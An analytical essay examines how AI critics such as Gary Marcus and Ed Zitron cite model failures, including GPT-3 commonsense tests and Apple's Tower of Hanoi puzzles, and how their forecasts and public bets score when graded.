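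In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple questions that had defeated GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. That August he and Davis did the same for GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of the GPT-2 questions and six of the GPT-3 questions to a newer version of GPT-3, and published the answers in *My Bet*. Some of them were:

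| Situation | Model that failed | Its answer | Answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | GPT-2 | Five trophies | Three |
| One cookie on each of four plates | GPT-2 | 24 cookies | Four |
| Somebody grew up in Mykonos and speaks fluent... | GPT-2 | Creole | Greek |
| Keys left in a pub | GPT-2 | On an old genie in a tower in England | In my purse |
| A table too wide for the doorway | GPT-3 | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
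| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | GPT-3 | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |

Alexander counted five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures as fixed, depending on how strictly they are marked, and gave the new model 4.5 out of 6 on the other six questions. He was defending a bet about image generators, and he concluded more generally that each fault Marcus finds disappears within a year or two. In 2023 *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 questions correctly.

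Davis and Marcus found a flaw in Alexander's method. He had retested only questions that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. If a model with a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly were retested only on the questions it had missed, it would get about half of them right. It would seem to have improved a lot even if its developers had changed nothing.

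To avoid citing only failures, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran their whole set of tests in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. In 2020 GPT-3 had succeeded in 71 of 157 tests, or 45 percent. The 2022 version succeeded in 40 of 80, or 50 percent, but it also failed some tests that the older version had passed. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the older version correctly answered seven, while the newer one answered five.

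Their rerun is better evidence than Alexander's six questions, but with samples this small, chance could easily produce a difference of 5 percentage points or hide an improvement of 15. The marking was also strict. In 2020 GPT-3 wrote that a person who put grape juice in cranberry juice died. In the rerun it wrote that the drink would not taste great but would probably be fine. Davis and Marcus marked this answer as flawed, so it did not count as a success. They said the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but the percentages do not show this.

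Neither side isolated the effect of model size. Marcus identified the 2022 model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning, so even a large improvement would not have shown that scaling alone fixes such mistakes.

Marcus and Davis were open about GPT-3's successes in this episode. The magazine article displayed failures, but its supplement, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, reports the results of all 157 tests with the settings used, and shows that GPT-3 passed as many tests as it failed. Davis described a later batch, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically" and noted that he had left out about ten correct answers to one of the stories.

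### Does fixing the example fix the fault?

Marcus never denied that the examples improved. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander, he agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He claimed that they still had no internal model of the world, which was why he and Davis could still make them fail so easily. When a new way of prompting GPT-3 to think step by step became popular, Davis made it fail on his first try. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 concluded that it would take nine months.

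This position is reasonable up to a point, since a student who memorises the answers to last year's exam has not learned the subject. Alexander accepted that Marcus might be right that some ingredient is missing, but denied that the published failures showed it.

Failures support the claim only if later successes can count against it. Marcus and Davis made a test of this kind possible by sorting their questions into six kinds, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Someone could write new questions of each kind by a fixed rule and put them to every major model. If the fault persists, the failure rate on new questions should stay high even as the old ones become easy. A commenter on the GPT-4 retest similarly argued that if a class of problems stays hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing. Chollet has built such a benchmark,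 ARC-AGI, and its results also include the puzzles that models get right.

Marcus's tests in early 2025 were less careful. He asked ChatGPT for a table of every American state with its population, area and median household income, then asked it to add population densities, and later to count the vowels in the name of each Canadian province. The answers left out states and contained other mistakes. In February a LessWrong user pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The user gave similar tasks to o1, which cost $20 a month. It listed all 50 states, added the densities and counted the vowels in the states' names, but the user stopped before trying the provinces.

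Marcus was arguing about the prospects for AGI, so he needed to use the best model he could get. His choice would have been fine for an article about what people get from free chatbots. The retest was not rigorous either. The user presented a small set of successes, with one good run of each task, and admitted that the tables probably still contained some wrong figures.

### Apple's puzzles

The most famous failures of 2025 came from *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models of the same kind as o1 (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They wanted problems with adjustable difficulty and answers the models were unlikely to have memorised, so they used four puzzles and had a program check every move. They usually ran each puzzle 25 times at each level of difficulty, and the resulting success rates are much better evidence than a gallery of failures.

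The best-known of the four was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones both kinds failed almost completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about 8 disks. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help.

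In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the results "pretty devastating" and said the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI now seemed "truly remote". More than 150,000 people read the post, a record for his newsletter, and the Guardian ran an adaptation. The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, and that its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

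The post left out the finding that reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Marcus also wrote that Claude could "barely do 7 discs" because its accuracy was below 80 percent. But a solution with 7 disks takes at least 127 correct moves in a row. If errors are independent, a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time gets about one move in 570 wrong. That error rate would be too high for banking software, but it doesn't show that the model can't follow the rules.

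Marcus did volunteer the best objection he had seen, that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks. He answered that we build computers to do what people can't, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. That is a sensible goal, but a person who gets lost at move 40 can still reason, so his answer changes the question from whether models can reason to whether they are as dependable as an ordinary program.

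### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely shared rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment by Alex Lawsen, who credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen made three main objections.

One was that the models ran out of space. Apple allowed them up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about ten tokens a move, that is enough for 12 or perhaps 13 disks, so a model could not have listed the solutions to the largest puzzles. But a solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus conceded the point about the largest puzzles and correctly said that the limit couldn't explain the failures at 8. Lawsen, who had corrected an error in an earlier draft, accepted that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that models stop early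 because they misjudge how much room they have, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Marcus welcomed this kind of result as "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI". Both he and the Apple team compared writing a program to using software in a maths exam, where the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method. The comparison is a little unfair, because writing a correct program for any number of disks arguably shows a better understanding of the method than listing all 32,767 moves.

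The last objection was the most damaging. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution. Apple had nevertheless tested models on such puzzles and scored the models as failing.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as "an error-ridden joke". It did contain errors, and according to Marcus, Lawsen had admitted that it began as a joke. But the paper Marcus was defending did mistakenly include impossible puzzles, and he doesn't mention them in either of his two follow-up posts. This is the clearest case of selective citation in the dispute, because Marcus answered the weaker objections at length and told readers that nobody had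 a convincing reply.

Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. In their response to critics, they call the larger crossings "less suitable" for testing planning, which understates the problem, because those puzzles have no solution. They answered other criticisms well. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, too early for the answer's length to matter. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The collapse remained when the team removed the randomness from one model's choice of words.

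In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a Spanish team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the two most disputed tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still broke down at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse and often got stuck in loops. On River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, the model reliably handled up to 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. So Apple's critics were right about River Crossing, but Apple was right that output limits could not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi failures.

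### What explains the collapse?

The dispute was partly about what a sudden drop in accuracy means. If each move had the same small, independent chance of error, accuracy would fall fairly gently as the puzzle grew. A model that solved 7 disks (127 moves) 80 percent of the time would solve 8 disks (255 moves) about 64 percent of the time, since 0.8^(255/127) ≈ 0.64. The observed drop was much steeper, which made it look as though reasoning itself had failed.

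Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation. At each step a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter and ignore the rest. It does this slightly imprecisely. In long, repetitive tasks the small errors tend to point the same way, so they add up instead of cancelling out, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, where errors can go in two directions, accuracy on a task of length c is

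accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. Setting r so that the model again solves 7 disks 80 percent of the time gives:

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 64% | 33% |
| 9 | 511 | 41% | 9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17% | 2% |

The right-hand column looks like a collapse, although nothing about the model changes between rows. Raju and Netrapalli tested their full formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple rule for each move and shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the curve. The formula failed badly for one model on ordinary addition until they made the model follow a fixed method. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models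 they tested, but they have published their data.

Claude's near-zero score at 8 disks is lower than even the right-hand column, and giving up may explain part of the gap. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) separated Tower of Hanoi failures in which a model wrote that the puzzle was too long and gave up from those in which it tried and made a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple had tested, gave up in 73 percent of its failures, and DeepSeek's R1 in 66 percent. Models that wrote that the puzzle was too long overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24 percent. Further training on examples without such statements cut the behaviour by more than half.

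This supports Lawsen's guess about misjudged space, at least for the models in Apple's paper. But the guess doesn't explain most failures by the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 11 percent of them came from giving up, and the model usually attempted a solution and made a mistake.

Other tests from 2026 give a mixed picture. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on three problems of adjustable size when it could reason first, but did no better than guessing when it couldn't. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that a version of R1 made errors less than 1 percent of the time, but that errors grew more common as the chains got longer. The result most favorable to the critics comes from *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), a November test in which models had to prove that programs were equivalent. Most attempts ended well before the limit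 of 128,000 tokens and nearly all failed, even though 21 of the proofs needed only a single line. GLM-5.2 completed two proofs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed none.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on Apple's original puzzles. Marcus had predicted that scores of papers would reinforce Apple's results, and some have. But the month after he wrote that those results might be a knockout blow, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad without tools, so failing the 8-disk puzzle was a poor guide to what such models could do on hard problems.

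### When failures are enough

Critics have good reasons to publish failures without a matching list of successes. Companies already publicize the successes. Alexander's own account of the hype cycle begins with somebody releasing a model and showing it do amazing things, and nobody expects a product launch to include a representative sample. Critics may also lack access to the models. In 2020 OpenAI's Brockman told Marcus and Davis that they would get access to GPT-3, but they got none until the company opened the model to everyone in November 2021, so somebody else had to run their tests. Outsiders in that position can hardly measure an error rate, and it is unfair for a company to withhold access and then complain about small samples.

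A single failure can also be decisive, depending on the claim. One dangerous answer refutes a company's claim that its model never gives dangerous advice. LeCun once shared an example from Nabla in which a supposed patient asked GPT-3 whether they should kill themselves, and it replied that they should. That answer is enough to conclude that the model should not have been advising patients, whatever its success rate.

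The number of attempts matters when a critic disputes a claimed error rate. Suppose a developer claims one error in a million answers and a critic finds one in 100 tries. If the claim were true, only about one in 10,000 sets of 100 tries would contain an error, so the claim is almost certainly false. If the developer had claimed one error in 1,000, a critic would find at least one in 100 tries almost 10 percent of the time, so the failure would be weak evidence against the claim. Readers can't judge how strong the evidence is unless the critic says how many tries it took.

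Retests can be biased too, because published examples may enter the training data of later models. If a model learns the answer to a famous question without getting better at similar ones, the retest will exaggerate its progress. To check for this, Alexander tried similar questions, and the GPT-4 retest included a couple of reworded ones. The models did just as well on these. A commenter on the GPT-4 retest added that the articles mostly contained the wrong answers, so copying them would not obviously help. Still, Marcus was right that outsiders could not rule out training on the examples, because OpenAI kept its training data secret.

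### What a fair citation would include

A critic who wants a failure to count as evidence about progress should report four things:

- **How they chose the questions**, including how many they tried and whether they left out correct answers.
- **Which model they used**, with its version, settings and date, and whether it had tools or time to reason.
- **How often it failed**, with enough trials to make the rate meaningful. Even 300 answers without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent.
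- **When they will test again**, using new questions of the same kind and keeping the old marking rules.

Davis and Marcus came close to this standard in 2022. In their tests that June, text-davinci-002, at a temperature of 0.7, failed 32 of 80 commonsense questions, while the 2020 version had failed 70 of 157 tests. Developers should meet the same standard when they demonstrate what their models can do, and they have far more money to do so.

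## How do the critics' forecasts fare when they are graded?

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year in a tweet. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, graded the same seven in 2025 at Marcus's request and gave him 3.25 out of 7. They agreed about most of what had happened in 2024 but interpreted the predictions differently.

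### Seven predictions, two graders

Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better matched what happened that year. This helps with vague predictions, which can sound right even when their opposites sound just as right. In the table, a moat is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, and hallucinations are claims a model has made up.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Opposite | Habryka's score |
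|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies seldom need to cut prices | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | A leader can profit without much fear of rivals | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest in US history | 0 |
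| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or far fewer or more winners | 0.1 |

Habryka thought "no massive advance" was plainly false. In 2024 developers had worked out how to build reasoning models, which he considered roughly the biggest advance since the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs. OpenAI had also published o3's test results before the year ended. Marcus replied that he had specified GPT-5 as the yardstick when practically everybody thought it was imminent, and that it had not appeared. Forecasts from the time partly support his claim about what people expected. In January 2024 a prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76 percent chance of being released that year, and in May the median forecast for its release was still December.

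So Marcus was right about the product, against the odds, but wrong about the advance. One participant in the discussion pointed out that this grade depends on a brand name. If OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the prediction would have failed with identical technology. Another participant suggested that Marcus would have been fairly clearly correct if he had predicted that larger initial training would not produce a system in 2024 that improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That prediction concerns pure scaling, where Marcus's record is strongest, but his tweet was not limited to it.

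A few people in the discussion doubted that reasoning models mattered much. One suspected that OpenAI had released them to distract investors from the lack of a better base model. That view was defensible in early 2025 but hard to maintain after a reasoning model reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July. A grader might still refuse to count o3 because the public could not use it until 2025. That would leave only o1 and its more expensive version, so half a point seems fair.

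Corporate adoption is harder to grade. Habryka gave Marcus no credit because every company seemed to be trying to put AI into its products. Marcus answered that trying to adopt AI isn't the same as adopting it, and that many companies had run pilot projects without getting the returns they expected. Another participant cited surveys in which companies' average number of AI uses in production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024, and adoption by American firms grew by 78 percent a year. But growth rates don't show whether adoption was modest, since a rise from 5 to 9 percent of firms is growth of 80 percent.

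The word "lasting" causes more trouble because it can be read two ways. Habryka took the prediction to mean that adoption would be modest and would last, but he later accepted that Marcus might have meant that it would not last very well. Nobody could have checked either version by the end of 2024. In October 2026 Marcus was still writing about studies that found few measurable financial effects from spending on AI, but low returns are not the same as low adoption. I would leave this prediction ungraded, or give it half a point if the total has to be out of seven.

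Marcus's forecast of the number of models was wrong, but a vaguer one, such as "at least seven", would have been right. Habryka found more than 20 models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, from over ten companies. Marcus said that there were very few such models when he made the forecast and that people were surprised to hear they would become common. But people in Habryka's circles had expected dozens since mid-2023.

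Habryka's least convincing grade was for Marcus's forecast of modest profits. Habryka counted the chip maker Nvidia, whose profits were enormous, and Marcus objected that this definition was Habryka's own. A participant who rejected most of Marcus's other objections agreed with this one. In his list for 2025, published before Habryka graded him, Marcus again forecast modest profits but made an exception for chip makers, so he had evidently been thinking of the companies that build models.

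If the three disputed predictions, on the advance, adoption and profits, each scored half a point, the total would rise from 3.25 to 4.65. Habryka thought that 4 was arguable and 5 a serious stretch. Marcus called the review "incredibly uncharitable" and said that one could pick holes in almost any set of predictions this way. He may be right about that, but a full score of seven would require a charitable reading of every prediction, and the prediction of 7 to 10 models fails on any reading because there were 20.

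### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025 were a better test, because he marked some as high-confidence. He predicted that AGI would not arrive that year, and that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had set in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In April, after Meta's disappointing release of its Llama 4 model, he wrote that all 25 still seemed to be on track. At the end of the year, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

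That is 94 percent, about what one would hope for from someone who said he was highly confident. But a high success rate can also come from easy questions. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, averages (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If "high confidence" meant 95 percent, Marcus scored

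(16 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 17 ≈ 0.055

A rival who gave each of the same predictions 90 percent would have scored 0.057, almost the same. The record shows unusual skill only if well-informed people had expected something else. Elon Musk had, since he guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus did very well compared with Musk, but gained little over the many forecasters who also thought AGI unlikely in 2025. When he extended the prediction to 2026 and 2027, he admitted that it "no longer will surprise many people".

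Other commentators' assessments of 2025 were favourable to Marcus but general. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, wrote that the backlash after the botched release of GPT-5 was validating what Marcus had said for years. The podcast Keen On America described his warnings as "eerily accurate". Newport gave the most specific support in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describing how OpenAI's agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Newport is a sceptic and quotes Marcus in the article, but he also cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said the industry had been making "overpredictions". None of the three went through the list, so they can't confirm the score of 16 out of 17.

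A forecaster can also do well on the questions he chose while something important happens that they don't cover. In the April post where he declared all 25 predictions on track, Marcus cited a new study in which language models fell far short of solving Olympiad-level problems. Three months later, OpenAI's experimental model achieved its gold-medal score.

The forecast about AGI in 2026 and 2027 is still open. Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) pointed out that Musk had quietly moved his date for superhuman AI from 2025 to 2027. Other loud optimists have mostly been wrong too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts that August, of which only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. However, the site picks the loudest predictions, and the people who make them are probably not the best forecasters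 among the optimists.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions are not always generous. The team behind the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, gave its own predictions 5 out of 10 in 2025. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* includes a reader's comment that the team could have got away with claiming 7.

### Grading 2,218 claims

Dave Goldblatt tried to grade everything in Marcus's newsletter. In March 2026 he published a dataset of 2,218 claims from its 474 posts, using Claude to grade each claim against the evidence available on 2 March. As a more cautious cross-check, he used ChatGPT to compare 164 themes with AI companies' own documents. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more right than wrong on the claims that evidence could settle.

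The results varied a lot by topic. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage, Goldblatt reported that 57 percent of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucinations were graded as supported, while 41 percent of his 63 claims about a financial bubble were graded as contradicted. Claims could also be graded as mixed or pending. Marcus did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault, such as a security weakness. He did worst on claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and according to Goldblatt he made more of them as the contradictions accumulated.

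The verdicts on the bubble may change. One participant asked whether Marcus had ever given a date for the crash. Without one, the prediction can't be called wrong just because the crash hasn't happened yet. On 5 November 2026 Marcus wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the market's losses at $2.5 trillion. If this turns out to be the start of the crash, some of the 26 claims were right, though any that implied it would come soon were still wrong.

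No human checked the verdicts, and Claude did not record its reasons or sources. For example, Claude marked one claim as supported that said Tesla's names for its driver-assistance software mislead customers and may cause deaths. When a reader asked why, Goldblatt pointed to federal investigations, but he agreed that the dataset itself amounts to "Claude said so". He called the dataset closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict".

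Goldblatt also acknowledged that it is circular to have language models judge claims about language models, and said he had no clean answer. Feedbagel's *Study Finds Frontier AI Models Disagree on Two-Thirds of Basic Fact-Check Claims* gives some idea of how much a model's verdict is worth. Five leading models judged 1,000 claims, and at least one broke from the majority on 672 of them. If each model had the same independent chance q of dissenting, then

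1 − (1 − q)^5 = 0.672

which makes q about 20 percent. Random errors of that size would not hide a large difference between topics, which is how Goldblatt defends his percentages. A bias common to both models would be a bigger problem, because it would not average out over 2,218 claims or over 2 million.

Marcus's percentage also depends on what counts as a claim. One reader found that many of the supported claims were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." That remark raises his percentage as much as a correct forecast of something nobody else expected.

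### Right in the details, wrong overall

Claude scored each claim separately, so we can't tell from the dataset whether the true claims support the larger ones. Suppose a critic correctly reports ten times when a chatbot invented a legal case, and wrongly concludes that the AI industry will collapse. That critic scores 10 out of 11, or 91 percent.

Besides the reports, the critic's conclusion requires that developers can't stop the product from inventing cases, that this fault makes it useless to most customers, and that losing those customers brings down the companies. If each of these three claims has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, and finding an eleventh invented case would barely raise it.

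Programming shows how the second step can fail. Language models invent functions that don't exist, but a program that calls one usually stops with an error, which a coding agent can read before trying again. So a critic can be right that models still make things up but wrong to conclude that they are useless for writing software. One Hacker News participant made this argument against Marcus, and added that even enthusiasts agree that models hallucinate. Because both sides would predict hallucinations, that prediction can't help anyone choose between them.

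Another participant proposed scoring chains of claims together, so that a true claim would earn less when a writer uses it to support a false one. That would be fairer to readers, who mostly want to know about the conclusion. But graders would need much more judgment to decide which claims Marcus meant as evidence for which conclusions, and he can reasonably say that he sometimes posts about a hallucination without meaning to support a broader conclusion.

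### Zitron's record

Dan Luu's 2026 review of Zitron works the other way round. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that had not yet come due, that nothing could refute or that were almost bound to come true. Nearly all of the rest had failed. Some of the failures were:

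| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow (November 2024) | Revenue rose by 22, 15 and 17 percent in 2025 |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was absurd | It had 750 million by the deadline |
| Cursor, a programming tool, had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |
| Hallucinations were as good as they would get, which capped what AI could do | Performance kept improving |

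Luu grades the reasoning as well as the outcome, because luck also affects whether a forecast comes true. Zitron's case that Meta was dying relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures showed use of its products generally rising. His claims about Google also conflict with each other. He said Google was desperate enough to push AI into everything, but a company doing that could easily have given Gemini 500 million users.

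In another case, the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked Zitron's spreadsheet estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, which seemed to cast doubt on the company's own figure. The spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. Correcting these errors brought the estimate into line with the company's figure.

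Zitron has also made claims about the past, which are easier to check than forecasts. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Taken literally, together these mean that AI did not improve between December 2023 and January 2026, a period that includes the first reasoning models and the Olympiad gold medal. Luu allows that Zitron may have been speaking loosely, and notes that he admitted to limited improvements in mid-2026. But even a loose claim that little changed describes those two years poorly.

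Zitron once wrote that he stood by his prediction but no longer saw much use in giving dates, and would instead describe what would happen when the bubble popped. Clear conditions could have made his forecast easier to grade, but according to Luu, he later made fewer dated predictions and more that could not be proved wrong. Luu speculates that this may have been a reaction to earlier failures.

Zitron's defenders often say that he is early, not wrong. They may prove right about the AI bubble. *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, in The Argument, dates his first claim of a bubble to March 2024, 32 months before Marcus wrote that it might have popped.

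Critics can't defend the claim that models had stopped improving by saying it was early, because the claim was about the past. The bubble couldn't support it either because, as Luu points out, a collapse of OpenAI and Anthropic would change who makes money from the models but wouldn't make the models worse.

Luu's results still depend on which predictions he counted. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI did not collapse within two years, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu corrected the Reddit user but left the prediction out of his own count, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options. Leaving out such safe predictions is sensible, but it mostly removes ones that came true. The two critics' scores aren't comparable, because Goldblatt kept Marcus's truisms while Luu excluded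 Zitron's.

Luu says that his review almost certainly contains several errors, partly because he found the material tiring to check. After publication he corrected a passage where he had mistaken a remark about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5. His tone is scornful throughout, but he gave good marks to the programmer Steve Yegge, whose predictions he thought were better than their raw score.

### Brooks's dated list

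Rodney Brooks decided what he would be graded on before he knew the results. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In his seventh review, in January 2025, he said the purpose was to hold himself accountable. He published another on 1 January 2026.

This format takes away several of the choices that helped Marcus and Zitron. Brooks can't pick only the predictions that turned out well or quietly drop a deadline, because readers have had the list since 2018. His forecast that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 could also fail if it emerged before 2023. If Marcus had written his 2022 essay this way, he would have had to replace "may already be running into scaling limits" with a date and an observable outcome. For instance,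 a forecast of no large improvement within two years would have failed when GPT-4 came out a year later.

Forecasts with dates still leave some room for interpretation. Brooks grades his own, and somebody has to decide whether a next big thing is "generally agreed". When he explained that his forecast about the end of the deep-learning era meant only the end of the hype, he changed what the prediction was about but not its date.

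In January 2025 Brooks also announced that he would change his rules slightly after that year's review, since most of his predictions had been about the first few years. He told his readers a year in advance, which is some evidence that he wasn't changing the rules to avoid failing.

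## Do bets hold critics to their predictions?

Brooks grades his own predictions and loses no money when he gets one wrong. A bet gives the forecaster an opponent, who has good reason to object to vague wording before the result is known. Since 2022 Marcus has offered Elon Musk three bets and made one with Miles Brundage. All four are about how soon AI will match or surpass people, not whether pure scaling will hit a wall, so they can't settle the claim that made him famous.

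### The offers to Elon Musk

Around the end of May 2022, Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, proposed a $100,000 bet the next day. Adapting something he had just written with Ernest Davis, he listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
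- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Other people matched Marcus's money, starting with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the betting site Long Bets, offered to host the bet, but Musk did not reply.

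He might well have won. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also shows a 96 percent forecast that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements will happen before 2030. Marcus was less confident in the letter than the size of the bet suggests, writing only that seven years "might well not be enough". In a dated addition from June 2024, he specified that a single system would have to pass all three tests. This fits the original purpose, because three specialised programs would not amount to general intelligence.

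In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't be, and reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. This time Marcus's letter set out no tests for settling the bet. Marcus would almost certainly have won anyway, and AI Forecast Ledger grades Musk's prediction as a miss. But if the result had been close, the two men would have had to agree on what "smarter" meant with at least $1 million at stake.

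On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus offered to bet another million dollars and wrote two days later that he had again received no answer. The offers show that he was willing to put a large sum behind his doubts in public. They are weaker evidence than an accepted bet would be, because after Musk's silence in 2022 Marcus had little reason to expect to have to pay.

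### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, did accept. On 30 December, he and Marcus published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

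Let p be the probability that AI passes. On average, Brundage's side gains

2,000p − 20,000(1 − p) = 22,000p − 20,000

dollars, which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Marcus's side gains at any lower figure. Even if he had privately thought that AI had a 90 percent chance of passing, the bet would still have been a good one for him. His acceptance therefore says very little about his confidence, and the two men later added a note telling readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

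Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad bet. In January 2025, the 54 people forecasting the result on Metaculus gave him a 17 percent chance of winning. At those odds, Marcus would have had to stake almost five times as much as Brundage for the bet to be fair, but he staked a tenth as much.

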